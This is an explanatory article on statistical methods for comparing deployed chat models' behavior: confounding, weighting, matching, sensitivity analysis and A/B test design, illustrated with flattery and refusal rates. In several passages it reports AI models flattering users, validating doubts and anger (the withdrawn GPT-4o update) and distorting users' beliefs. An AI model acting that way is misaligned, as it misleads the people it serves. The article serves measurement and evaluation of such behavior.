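# Off-policy evaluation and matched-traffic comparison of deployed chat models

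## What it means to attribute a difference in behavior to a model

Companies that run chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep logs of users' conversations. An analyst can pass those logs to a grader (a person or a prompted model that labels replies by a fixed rule) and count how often each model flatters, deceives or refuses. The share of a model's replies that the grader marks is its behavior rate. Suppose one model's rate is twice another's. The gap may come from the models, the people who use them, or the applications around them. To learn what a model tends to do, the analyst has to separate the model's contribution from the others. Off-policy evaluation uses data that one model produced to estimate how another would have performed. Matched-traffic comparison gives every model the same conversations, or conversations from the same distribution,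 so that differences in the input cannot explain differences in the output.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe signs of this rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The paper does not attribute the rise to the new models. Risky topics had grown as a share of traffic, though the rates within those topics had also risen. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings. The rise was also gradual, whereas a model release is a sudden change. For comparisons between companies, the paper expects both "model-driven and user-driven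 effects".

The mix of topics in a model's traffic can change a behavior rate substantially. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the same team found the signs in about 8% of chats on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of chats on software development. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports similar variation in sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise), which appeared in 9% of guidance chats overall, 25% of those on relationships and 38% of those on spirituality.

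A model's refusal rate can triple while the model stays the same. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) tracked one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo in the riskier part of WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free chatbot. Its refusal rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Kireyev attributes the rise to the prompts, because adding the date to a statistical model that already included each prompt's content and risk score barely improved its predictions of refusals. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior across OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The median variation in rates was larger within one model's deployment than between successive models, although the reverse was true among the categories that changed most. OpenAI also changed its system prompts (the standing instructions that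 a product puts before every conversation) during those months, so the drift reflects changes in both the users and the product.

### A worked example

Take two invented models, A and B, with 1,000 logged chats each, and ignore sampling noise.

| | Flattery in personal chats | Flattery in coding chats | Raw rate | Rate on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 8.4% | 6% |
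| Model B | 24 of 200 (12%) | 24 of 800 (3%) | 4.8% | 7.5% |

Model B flatters more often than model A in both personal and coding chats. A still has the higher raw rate because four in five of its chats are personal, and both models flatter more often in personal chats. On an even mix of the two topics, B has the higher rate.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, give a textbook example from medicine. Open surgery for kidney stones had a higher success rate than a less invasive procedure on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%), but a lower rate overall (78% against 83%), because doctors gave the less invasive procedure to the easier cases. They found the same pattern in the advertising logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Users clicked the second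 ad on a page more often when the top ad was a strong one (7.5% of the time against 6.2%), but less often once the pages were split into two groups by the predicted strength of the second ad. Their likeliest explanation is that people who search with an intention to buy click more on everything. The example shows how logs can mislead, but its counts are small (one cell holds 32 clicks), so it is weaker evidence about ads.

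Causal inference describes this problem in terms of potential outcomes. The context is everything the model receives before it writes a reply, including the system prompt, any stored memory, the earlier turns, tool results and the user's latest message. Each context has two potential outcomes. Y(A) is whether A's reply would flatter, and Y(B) is whether B's would. The log contains only the outcome for the model the user happened to be using. Because chat models generate text partly at random, a potential outcome is really a probability. For example, Kireyev found one request for a children's-cartoon story that appeared word for word in ten conversations with the same model, which refused nine times and complied once.

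An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, including the population it averages over. A natural estimand here is the mean of Y(A) − Y(B) over all 2,000 chats. The raw comparison computes something else, namely the mean of Y(A) over A's chats minus the mean of Y(B) over B's chats. That subtraction changes the model and the chats at once, and a little arithmetic separates the two. On A's chats, B would flatter 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 3% = 10.2% of the time. So the raw gap splits as follows:

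8.4 − 4.8 = (8.4 − 10.2) + (10.2 − 4.8) = −1.8 + 5.4 = 3.6 points.

The −1.8 is the effect of using A instead of B on the same chats. The +5.4 is the effect of the traffic, which accounts for more than the whole gap. The calculation assumes that B's 12% would also hold for the personal chats that went to A.

Topic is the confounder in this example because it influences both which model people use and how often the replies are flattering. Software can also create a confounder. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe a router that sends harder questions to the larger model, which makes that model look worse in the logs than it is. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

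A user usually chooses a topic before the model has written anything, but pushes back in response to something the model wrote. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance chats where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. An analyst who compared only chats with equal amounts of pushback could therefore remove part of the difference between the models that the study was meant to find.

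The propensity is the probability that a given model (or a given reply) was chosen in a given context. In the example, the propensity for A is 80% in personal chats (800 of 1,000) and 20% in coding chats. Overlap, which the example satisfies, means that every option under comparison had some chance of occurring in each context. If B were available only inside a coding tool, the propensity for A in personal chats would be 100%. The log would then contain no personal chats with B, so no reweighting could recover B's 12% for those chats.

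Weak overlap makes estimates unreliable well before that point. Kireyev studies how refusals affect users, so the two options compared are refusing and complying. The problem arose with Llama-2-13b-chat, a heavily guarded model that refused 68% of risky prompts. For nearly half of the risky prompts, the estimated chance of refusal was above 90%, so Kireyev had few comparable prompts that the model had answered. Kireyev estimated that a refusal cut the share of users who wrote again by 24.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval 23 points wide. Dropping the prompts whose estimated chance of refusal was below 10% or above 90% reduced the estimate to 18 points.

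### Whose traffic to average over

A correct comparison of A and B still has more than one answer.

| Traffic | A flatters | B flatters | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's users (80% personal) | 8.4% | 10.2% | −1.8 points |
| B's users (20% personal) | 3.6% | 4.8% | −1.2 points |
| Everyone (50% personal) | 6.0% | 7.5% | −1.5 points |

All three rows are correct, but each gives the gap for a different group of users. A company considering moving A's users to B needs the row for A's users. The "Everyone" row depends on the relative traffic of the two products. If A had three times B's traffic, 65% of all chats would be personal and the gap would be −1.65 points.

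B flatters more in every row only because it flatters more in both topics. If A flattered in 4% of coding chats instead of 2%, B would flatter more on A's users, by 10.2% to 8.8%, but A would flatter more on B's users, by 5.2% to 4.8%. Which model flatters more would then depend on the population being measured. Williams and colleagues attach the same condition to their forecasts for unreleased models, stating that each predicted rate holds for the traffic they sampled.

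*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) defines two estimands: a model's marginal value, which is its average outcome over a target population, and its context-conditional value, which is its average outcome in one particular context. The context-conditional value better describes a model's dispositions. "10% in personal chats, 2% in coding" describes A wherever those rates hold, while "8.4%" also depends on A's present users. Even a complete list of such rates would not identify the model's underlying objective because, as Frauen and colleagues point out, different objectives can produce identical outputs in the situations observed so far and different outputs in new ones.

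### Behavior in the text and user reactions

A grader can find flattery, refusal and many kinds of deception in the reply. Only the user can supply a user reaction, such as whether they give a thumbs-up, write again or come back next week. The choice of method depends mostly on which kind of outcome the analyst wants to measure.

For behavior in the text, an analyst can usually obtain the missing potential outcome. The log lacks B's reply to a chat that went to A, but an analyst with access to B can give it the recorded context and read its reply. This relies on an assumption that Jin and Syrgkanis state, that nothing else about the user affects the reply once the context and the model are fixed. A user may be lonely or an expert, but a model with no other source of information can respond only to what has reached its context. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know why people chose one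 model over the other. The log doesn't need overlap either, since B can answer a personal chat even if no B user ever started one. The argument fails if the recorded context is incomplete, for example because memory or tool results are missing.

User reactions offer no such shortcut, because nobody can find out how a user would have rated a reply they never saw. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with signs of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, but they could not tell how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. With ratings, the user's own traits do matter, and they can bias the comparison even when the contexts match. In an example from Jin and Syrgkanis, a reader who likes concise prose picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly, so the rating reflects the reader's taste as well as the summary.

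Reactions also vary with the population, independently of the model's text. Kireyev estimated that a refusal by GPT-4o made users 7.6 percentage points less likely to send another message in WildChat's general traffic, and 2.9 points less likely in a sample weighted toward risky prompts. The model version was the same in both. For another model, Koala-13b, the raw difference between refused and answered users was 21 points, but adjusting for the prompts reduced it to about 3, because people who send risky prompts to that model tend to leave early whatever it replies.

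A sound experiment on how users react to a model can miss a change in what the model writes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested an update to GPT-4o on a small share of its users before release. The users seemed to like it, but neither this test nor the company's other pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. The users' favorable reaction may well have been genuine, but flattery in the text was a separate outcome that needed its own measurement.

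In long conversations the two kinds are hard to separate. A grader can label the model's fifth reply, but that reply responds to a context with five user messages, and all but the first are reactions to what the model wrote earlier. Sharma et al. found that conversations which distort a user's picture of reality mostly escalate, with the user building on each validation. Giving another model the context of the fifth reply shows what that model would do from there, but not whether a conversation with it would have reached that point.

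### Where the methods came from

Most of the methods were developed to measure user reactions, because the web companies that created them earned money from clicks. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used logs from the Yahoo! front page, which recorded whether a visitor clicked the displayed article but nothing about articles the visitor didn't see. They treated the task as off-policy evaluation, which uses data produced by one policy (the logging policy) to evaluate another (the target policy). A policy is a rule that gives each possible choice a probability in a given context. A chat model fits this definition, with whole replies as the choices.

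Random assignment, or A/B testing, assigns each user to a model at random, so no confounder, known or unknown, can systematically affect which model a user gets. Within-user comparison shows both systems to the same person. Search engineers did this by interleaving two rankings in a single list of results and checking which ranking's results got more clicks. Importance weighting, which Bottou and colleagues applied to Bing's advertising, weights each logged outcome by the probability that the target policy would make the same choice, divided by the probability that the logging policy would. In chat model evaluation, replay means giving a model a recorded conversation and having it write a new next reply. Li and colleagues used "replay" to mean stepping through a log and keeping only the visits where the new algorithm would have picked the article that the visitor actually saw. Combined designs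 generate replies by replay and use a small randomized experiment to learn how to score them.

Statistical adjustment is the easiest of the methods to apply, since it needs neither an experiment nor access to the models. It uses the existing log to compare A's personal chats with B's, as in the worked example. Whether this is enough depends on why people chose each model and how much of that reason the log records.

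## When users choose the model: the bias and what statistical adjustment can repair

In ordinary use, people choose a chat model rather than being assigned one. They pick it from a menu, pay for a plan that includes it, or stay with the one they know, and their reasons often also affect how the conversation goes.

### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Jin and Syrgkanis draw one for this problem with five variables: the context, the chosen model, the reply, the outcome (such as a rating) and a user state that the log doesn't record. The user state can include taste, skill, mood, or a sense of how hard the task really is. It directly affects both the choice of model and the outcome, so model and outcome can be correlated in the log even if every model writes the same replies. In their coding example, a developer's familiarity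 with a codebase may affect both which assistant the developer uses and whether the resulting patch works.

The graph also has no direct arrow from the user state to the reply, which assumes that the user state affects the reply only through the context and the choice of model. It has no direct arrow from the model to the outcome either, which assumes that the model affects a rating only through what it writes. This second assumption fails if a user sees the model's name and lets their opinion of the brand affect the rating.

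### How people end up with a model

Anthropic (2026) reports in the March edition of its Economic Index that paying users of its chat app used Opus, the most capable class of model on offer, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones, although the default was the cheaper Sonnet. For every extra $10 in the hourly wage paid for a task, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points. Among developers using the API, it rose by 2.8 points. The direction of the resulting bias depends on the outcome being measured as well as on how users choose models. If better-paid tasks are also harder, Opus's raw success rate understates its ability. The same pattern of choice would make Opus look better in a count of flattery, because coding chats contain less flattery than personal ones.

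The differences between companies are much larger. OpenRouter passes requests to hundreds of models, and its users choose the model for each request. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that programming and technology made up over 80% of the tokens (word fragments) that Claude models processed there. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the tokens for DeepSeek's models. A raw comparison of flattery between the two would mostly compare coding with roleplay. The difference in use would probably be smaller if counted by conversation, since programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones.

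Users who pay for a tier are probably more skilled on average. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, as judged by Claude. If experienced users are more common on paid plans, they would raise the success rates of the models reserved for those plans, while harder tasks would lower them, so the net bias could go either way. Paying customers might also rate more generously because they have already decided that the product is worth the money. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found little sign of this in a survey that drew its respondents mainly from Reddit and professional networks. Paying ChatGPT users gave it 3.87 out of 5 and free users gave it 3.72, a difference that chance could easily produce with 69 people in each group.

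Long-time users of a tool are a more selected group, since those who disliked it have left. In the same survey, people whose first AI chat tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who had come to it from another tool rated it 2.82. That 1.34-point gap is wider than the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated of the seven products surveyed (3.80 and 2.95). Awan and colleagues suggest that people anchor on their first tool, but the same pattern would appear if people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had stopped using it.

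The selection should be strongest when a company retires a model and then brings it back for those who ask. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. Anyone who switched back had seen GPT-5 and preferred GPT-4o, so their ratings would overstate how much other people would like it. If they also confide in it more than most people do, their chats would raise its measured rate of flattery too.

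Automatic routers usually bias the comparison against the larger model because they send it the harder queries. Frauen and colleagues add that annotators may be less likely to rate difficult or lengthy examples, which can distort a ranking further. Routers are easier to analyze in one respect, because the company can record every input they use, whereas a person may choose a model for reasons that aren't logged. But if a router always sends the same kind of query to the same model, there is no overlap between models on that kind of query, even with complete records.

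### Why the reply is easier to adjust than the reaction

In the graph, the user state directly affects the rating but not the text of the reply. If the log holds everything the model received, comparing the two models' replies in identical contexts therefore removes the confounding, but comparing their ratings does not. Jin and Syrgkanis make this assumption about replies only for a single round, because in a longer conversation the user state also influences the later messages that the model responds to.

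The first obstacle to adjustment is missing context. Suppose that model A's product has a memory feature and the log omits what it stored. If lonely people prefer A, and A's memory records that they are lonely, then loneliness affects both the choice of model and the reply, but the analyst can't see it. The second obstacle is limited overlap. Apart from greetings and popular copied prompts, almost no two contexts are identical, so the log rarely contains replies from both models to the same one. The analyst has to treat similar contexts as if they were the same, and any remaining difference can be a hidden confounder. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for adjustment in routing.

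### Stratification, matching and weighting

Stratification divides the log into groups, compares the models within each group and averages the differences, weighting each by its group's share of the target population's traffic. In the flattery example, A flattered 2 points less than B in personal chats and 1 point less in coding chats, which gives the gap of −1.5 points on an even mix.

That answer is only as good as the groups. Suppose that the personal chats divide further, like this:

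| Personal chats | Model A flatters | Model B flatters |
|---|---|---|
| About relationships | 50 of 200 (25%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| About anything else | 30 of 600 (5%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| All personal chats | 80 of 800 (10%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

The bottom row is unchanged, but A now flatters more often than B in both kinds of personal chat. B looked worse only because half of its personal chats were about relationships, compared with a quarter of A's. Of the 1,000 personal chats, 300 are about relationships, and on that mix A flatters in 11% and B in 8.8%. Averaging this gap of +2.2 points with the −1 from coding gives +0.6. The finer grouping therefore reverses the conclusion, and the analyst could not have predicted this from the two-topic table.

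*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) stratified 7,156 pull requests from five coding agents by task type. Pull requests are proposed changes to a codebase that its maintainers accept or reject. Maintainers accepted 77.9% of the requests from OpenAI's Codex and 61.6% of those from Cognition AI's Devin. Acceptance also varied widely by task type, with rates across all agents of 82.1% for documentation and 66.1% for new features. Devin had a higher acceptance rate than Codex for tests (64.7% against 59.6%) but a much lower one for bug fixes (45.6% against 83.0%). Of 64 comparisons between pairs of agents within a task type, only six remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Five of those were for bug fixes, and Devin's lead on tests was not among the six.

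Calendar time was also a confounder. Devin's requests covered 32 weeks and Codex's covered 12. When Pinna and colleagues kept only the 11 weeks common to all five agents, the overall gap between the two shrank from 16 points to 12. They could not control for the users' expertise or for how strict each project was. Splitting the data into finer groups also quickly leaves some groups with very few requests. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rate for documentation, 92.3%, but on only about 13 requests.

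Matching pairs individual chats instead of sorting them into fixed groups. An embedding model converts each context into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. For each chat with A, the analyst finds the chat with B whose list is closest, discards the pair if the distance is too great, and averages the differences in outcome. This estimates the gap on A's traffic, excluding chats without a good match. If the discarded chats are unusual, the result describes only A's ordinary traffic. Closeness in an embedding may also reflect subject matter more than the features that provoke flattery. "How do I apologize to my sister?" and "My sister is wrong, isn't she?" are about the same subject, but the second invites agreement.

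Matching on topic clusters is coarser, and Anthropic's data on experienced users suggest how much of the difference between users it leaves uncorrected. The 5-point difference in success between long-standing and newer users narrowed to about 3 points when Anthropic compared them within the same occupational task and the same cluster of requests, such as corporate financial analysis. With further controls for model, type of use and country, it was about 4 points. So people in the same narrow cluster still differ in ways that affect success. Suppose that 70% of A's users and 40% of B's are long-standing. Matching on clusters would then credit A with about 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points that are due to its users' experience.

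Weighting uses the propensity. The analyst trains a classifier to predict the chosen model from the context, then weights each chat by one divided by the estimated probability of the choice the user actually made. In the original flattery example, A's propensity was 80% in personal chats and 20% in coding chats. A's personal chats therefore get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and its coding chats a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted rate is

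(80 × 1.25 + 4 × 5) / (800 × 1.25 + 200 × 5) = 120 / 2,000 = 6%,

which matches the answer from stratification. The same calculation gives 7.5% for B. The cost is precision, because 200 coding chats now stand in for 1,000. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted chats that would be as informative, is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For A's 1,000 chats it is 640.

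A classifier that predicts the choice almost perfectly is a bad sign, because it means the models hardly overlap. Overlap within applications is limited on OpenRouter. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications there used two or more models in the latest month of data, and that the median application sent all its tokens to one model. Individuals mix more, and 82% of respondents in the survey by Awan and colleagues used at least two chat products. But people who use one for code and another for advice don't create overlap within either kind of task.

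### How much adjustment recovers

Researchers can test these methods on some benchmarks from router research, which record how every model did on every prompt. They can hide all but one model's result for each prompt, adjust the remaining results as if they were a real log, and compare the estimate with the full record.

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, did this to train routers. One of their two benchmarks, SPROUT, has 44,241 prompts and 13 models. For each prompt they kept one model's result at random, favoring models that had done well on it: a model with an accuracy of 1 was about 2.7 times as likely to be kept as one with an accuracy of 0. They then filled in the hidden results with a doubly robust estimate, which combines a prediction with weighting. For a model t and a prompt x it is

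prediction(t, x) + [t was used] × (observed outcome − prediction(t, x)) / propensity(t, x),

where the bracket equals 1 if the log contains t's result for that prompt and 0 otherwise. The second term uses the prediction errors that the log reveals to correct the predictions in general. With enough data, the estimate is right on average if either the prediction model or the propensity model is correct.

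When cost was ignored, a router trained without adjusting for selection scored 66.9 on SPROUT. The paper's best method scored 85.0, close to the 86.0 of a router trained on the full record. A simpler method, which predicts each model's outcome separately and picks the model with the highest prediction, scored 83.3, so much of the gain didn't require the more elaborate methods. One variant that adjusts for selection did worse than the unadjusted router at every setting that weighted cost heavily.

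The method assumes that the prompt's embedding captures everything that affects both the choice of model and the result. The simulated choice depended on how well each model actually did, which an embedding predicts imperfectly, so the test probably contained a little hidden confounding. Real users may also choose for reasons that don't appear in the prompt.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, report smaller gains on a harder problem, assigning models to whole categories of work under a budget. They measured the quality lost compared with an assignment based on the true scores. On simulated router logs, using the raw log without adjustment lost 0.0499. Weighting by the router's true probabilities reduced the loss to 0.0327, about a third less. When the probabilities were estimated, weighting lost 0.0375, and a doubly robust method lost 0.0435 despite its theoretical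 protection. None of the datasets they studied included the true probabilities, although a company that runs its own router could easily record them.

Adjustment also leaves the grader's biases in place. Khosravi and Huo prove that if a grader favors one model's style equally on every kind of work, the data look exactly as they would if that model were better, even after random reassignment. In a log of video recommendations that recorded both clicks and likes, they used clicks as the score and likes as the real goal. A perfect correction for selection raised the loss from 1.76 to 2.01 thousandths, because the selection bias had partly canceled the bias in the clicks. To address grader bias, *Meta-Router* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combines a few expert labels with many cheap preference judgments and estimates how far the judgments deviate from the expert labels for each kind of query.

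### When the log doesn't record the confounder

A negative control is a comparison that should show no difference if the adjustment has worked. If everyone used the same old model until B came out, the analyst can compare how people who later moved to B and people who didn't had rated the old model, adjusting for context as before. B can't have influenced ratings that predate it, so any remaining gap comes from differences between the users. This check works only if the hidden trait affected ratings then as it does now. Another control is available if two menu entries lead to the same model, since any adjusted difference between them must come from who picks which. The user's first message is a less reliable control, because people may write differently to a model they believe is clever. Passing one of these tests is evidence only against bias from traits that the test could have detected.

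Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden trait would have to be to erase the gap. Suppose that the trait multiplies the rate of flattery by g and is h times as common among one model's chats as among the other's. It can then create a false ratio between the two models of at most

g × h / (g + h − 1).

In the personal chats of the flattery example, B's rate is 12/10 = 1.2 times A's. Setting g equal to h and solving for a ratio of 1.2 gives about 1.7, which epidemiologists call the E-value. A trait that raises flattery by 70% and is 70% more common among B's chats could therefore account for the whole gap. Those are modest differences compared with the finer table, where relationship chats were twice as common for B and raised flattery fivefold, so they could produce a ratio of up to 10/6 ≈ 1.67.

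For Codex and Devin on bug fixes, the ratio of acceptance rates is 83.0/45.6 = 1.82 and the E-value is about 3. Few user traits would triple the chance of acceptance. But if Codex's users mostly submitted fixes to their own teams' projects, and those teams accepted nearly everything from colleagues, that might be enough to explain the difference. A critic can use the E-value to see how large an effect to look for, but needs to know the setting to judge whether an effect that large is plausible. Frauen and colleagues note that adapting sensitivity analysis to language model evaluation remains largely an open problem.

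In a natural experiment, something other than the user's preference changes the model. During an outage of B, for example, a product may send B's users to A. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes a setting that would suit such a study, OpenRouter, which lets developers name fallback models and publishes each model's uptime statistics. The comparison is valid if the timing of the outage is unrelated to what people are asking. Heavy load causes some outages, and traffic at busy hours may differ, so the fair comparison is with the same hours on other days. The comparison is also biased if impatient users leave when the service stalls, because A then gets only the patient ones.

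Changing the default model switches users who never open the menu. Suppose a product makes B its default, B's share of chats rises from 20% to 70%, and the overall rate of flattery rises from 6.3% to 7.05%. Dividing the change in flattery by the change in share gives 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 percentage points as the effect of using B instead of A. This estimate applies to users who switched because of the default, who may differ from those who choose a model deliberately. It assumes that the new default affected flattery only by changing which model people used, and that the system prompt and the mix of users stayed the same.

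A change in access can bring in new users. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming had often made up more than 80% of the tokens sent to xAI's models. In late November 2025 the mix suddenly broadened toward roleplay and other uses, just as some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free. An analyst who treated the free offer as a natural experiment would have attributed the new users' behavior to the model.

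Rate limits create a sharper break. Some products switch a user to a smaller model after a set number of messages, so the analyst can compare replies just before and just after the limit. This works only if the messages on either side are alike. Users who know about the limit may save the larger model for important questions, and Anthropic suggests that some of its users do something similar, using Sonnet for simpler tasks to avoid reaching their usage limits. The comparison also covers only people who use the product enough to reach the limit, and the smaller model continues conversations that the larger one helped to write.

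## Randomly assigning users to models

A chat company can use an A/B test to randomly assign each user to one model for the length of the test. It then doesn't have to wait for an outage or a rate limit to move people between models. In the causal graph, random assignment removes the arrow from the user state to the choice of model. Users' taste, skill and loneliness still affect how a chat goes, but they no longer affect which model answers.

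Suppose the company in the flattery example assigns its 2,000 chats at random, half to each model. About half of each model's chats will then be personal, so A will flatter in about 6% of its chats and B in about 7.5%. If relationship chats also differ from other personal chats, as in the finer table, random assignment will produce rates of about 6.5% for A and 5.9% for B. In both cases, the analyst gets the right answer without knowing that relationship chats matter. Any one test will still have small imbalances due to chance, which the confidence interval allows for. Overlap holds by design because each model has a 50% chance of receiving any chat.

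### Setting up the test

Randomizing by user keeps each person on one model throughout the test. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tested eight successive models this way for the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test ran for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm (the group of users given one model).

The alternative is to randomize by conversation. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* Each new conversation was assigned one version of the agent and kept that version if the user came back to it. The same person can then use both versions, which removes some of the differences between people from the comparison but lets experience with one version affect how they use the other. A company could also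 randomize every turn. Both models would then receive the same mix of conversation histories, but those histories would contain replies from both models, which wouldn't happen if either were deployed alone.

A test can randomize users but count smaller units, such as turns. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) did this to compare two versions of a customer-service assistant, with 1,328 users on the old version and 1,346 on the new one. The share of replies that offered a human agent fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The rate at which users solved their problems themselves rose by 5.1 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2 to +12. The test therefore showed that the new version offers a human agent less often, but not whether it helps more users solve their problems themselves. It also helps to check the group sizes in any such test, because a lopsided split usually means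 the random assignment is broken. The small difference here could easily arise by chance if each user was equally likely to get either version.

Everything except the model should stay the same in both arms, including the system prompt, tools, memory settings and interface. Otherwise the test measures the combined effect of everything that differs. Hiding the model's name prevents its reputation from affecting the ratings. The arms also have to run at the same time, or any change in a model's behavior over time will be mixed up with the difference between the models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its own October tests of GPT-5, made through the API, with another group's results from mid-August. GPT-5's behavior had reversed, while GPT-4o's was about the same.

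The log should record the assigned model, the model that wrote each reply, the full context, the reply and the user's reactions. It should also list people who never opened the app during the test, because leaving them out can undo the randomization. For example, one of Meta's two main measures, "engagement depth", averages total use over only the users who engaged at all. If a new model draws in some occasional users, they can lower that average even though nobody is using the product less.

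### How many replies a test needs

For two behavior rates, p_A and p_B, the number of independent replies needed in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Distinguishing 6% from 7.5% takes about 4,400 replies per arm. Serious misbehavior is much rarer, and distinguishing 20 bad replies per 100,000 from 30 takes about 392,000 replies per arm. With that many replies, the analyst would expect to find about 78 bad ones from one model and 118 from the other.

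Replies to the same user are not independent, since someone who provokes flattery once will probably do so again. If each user contributes m replies and any two of them have a correlation of r, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, called the design effect. With 20 replies per user and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the test needs about 764,000 replies per arm, from about 38,000 users. An analyst who ignores the clustering in this case will report confidence intervals that are 28% too narrow. If grading costs more than recruiting, the company can grade only five replies per user. That lowers the design effect to 1.2 and the number of replies per arm to about 470,000, but requires 94,000 users.

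Data from before the experiment can reduce the noise. Let Y be a user's rate of flattery during the test and X the same user's rate in the weeks before it. The analyst replaces Y with

Y − θ × (X − average X),

where θ is the slope from a regression of Y on X. This subtracts the part of each user's result that their history already predicted. The variance falls to (1 − c²) times its former value, where c is the correlation between X and Y. If each user also had 20 graded replies before the test, and the same people provoke both models, a within-user correlation of 0.05 implies that c is about 0.51. The requirement falls by about a quarter, from 764,000 replies to 563,000. X has to come from before the assignment because, like users' pushback, anything later may be partly the model's doing.

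Predicted ratings can help when few users leave real ones. Users rated only about 5% of interactions in the OpenHands tests, so Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict ratings from features such as the user's apparent mood and whether the agent pushed code. For each arm, they took the average real rating and adjusted it by a multiple of the difference between the average predictions for unrated and rated sessions. They report that this narrowed confidence intervals by about 40% on average. For example, the interval for Claude Sonnet 4's advantage over Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrank from between −4% and 12% to between 2% and 8%. The reported gain looks too large, because the predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, which by the standard formula should narrow an interval by about 4%. A 40% gain would require a correlation of about 0.8.

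### When people switch models

Random assignment decides which model people start with, but some will switch. Suppose 20% of users have one personal chat each and 80% have one coding chat each, with the original flattery rates (10% and 2% for A, 12% and 3% for B). Suppose also that every personal user who gets B dislikes it and goes back to A through the menu, while nobody assigned to A can reach B.

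| Comparison | A's arm flatters | B's arm flatters | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by assigned model | 3.6% | 4.4% | +0.8 points |
| Without the people who switched | 3.6% | 3.0% | −0.6 points |
| If nobody could switch | 3.6% | 4.8% | +1.2 points |

Dropping the switchers reverses the sign of the difference, because it removes the personal chats from B's arm but not from A's. Comparing users by assigned model, called intention-to-treat analysis, preserves the randomization. It estimates what the company wants to know, which is what would happen if B became the default and the menu stayed. But it understates the difference between the models, because a fifth of B's arm was using A.

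Dividing the +0.8 by the 80% of B's arm who used B gives +1.0. This is the complier effect, the effect on people who use whichever model they are assigned. The calculation assumes that assignment affects flattery only through the model used. Here the compliers are the coding users, and their difference is 3% − 2%, or one point. This test can't measure the +1.2 effect for the whole population because B never answered a personal user.

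### Memory and novelty

Memory can let one model affect the other's results. If a user spends a week with model A and then a week with model B, A may store a note that the user is a gifted inventor, and B will read it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Rotating each user through the conditions doesn't remove this problem. *MemUse* (2026) switched people at random between memory setups over four months, with an average of 6.3 sessions per user in each setup. Random rotation balances the order, but every session after the first still follows sessions under other setups.

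The problem also affects tests in which each user gets only one model. If A was the old default, users in both arms start with saved memories and unfinished conversations that A helped write, so B's early replies partly reflect A. The company can give each arm a separate memory store, discard the first days of data or test only on new accounts. Using new accounts best avoids A's influence, but their owners may use the product differently from established customers.

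Novelty can bias a comparison when it wears off in only one arm. In the seven-week nutrition trial in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), people used their chatbots less over time in every group. A decline common to all groups needn't bias the comparison between them. But when existing users try a new model, only that arm has something new to explore, and a seven-day test like Meta's may end before the interest fades. A longer test can check whether the effect lasts. *WeSearch* (2026) followed one-week tests of a search system in WeChat with a month-long one. Clicks on articles were still 2.27% higher per user, so novelty alone did not explain the early gains.

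### When the arms stop having the same conversations

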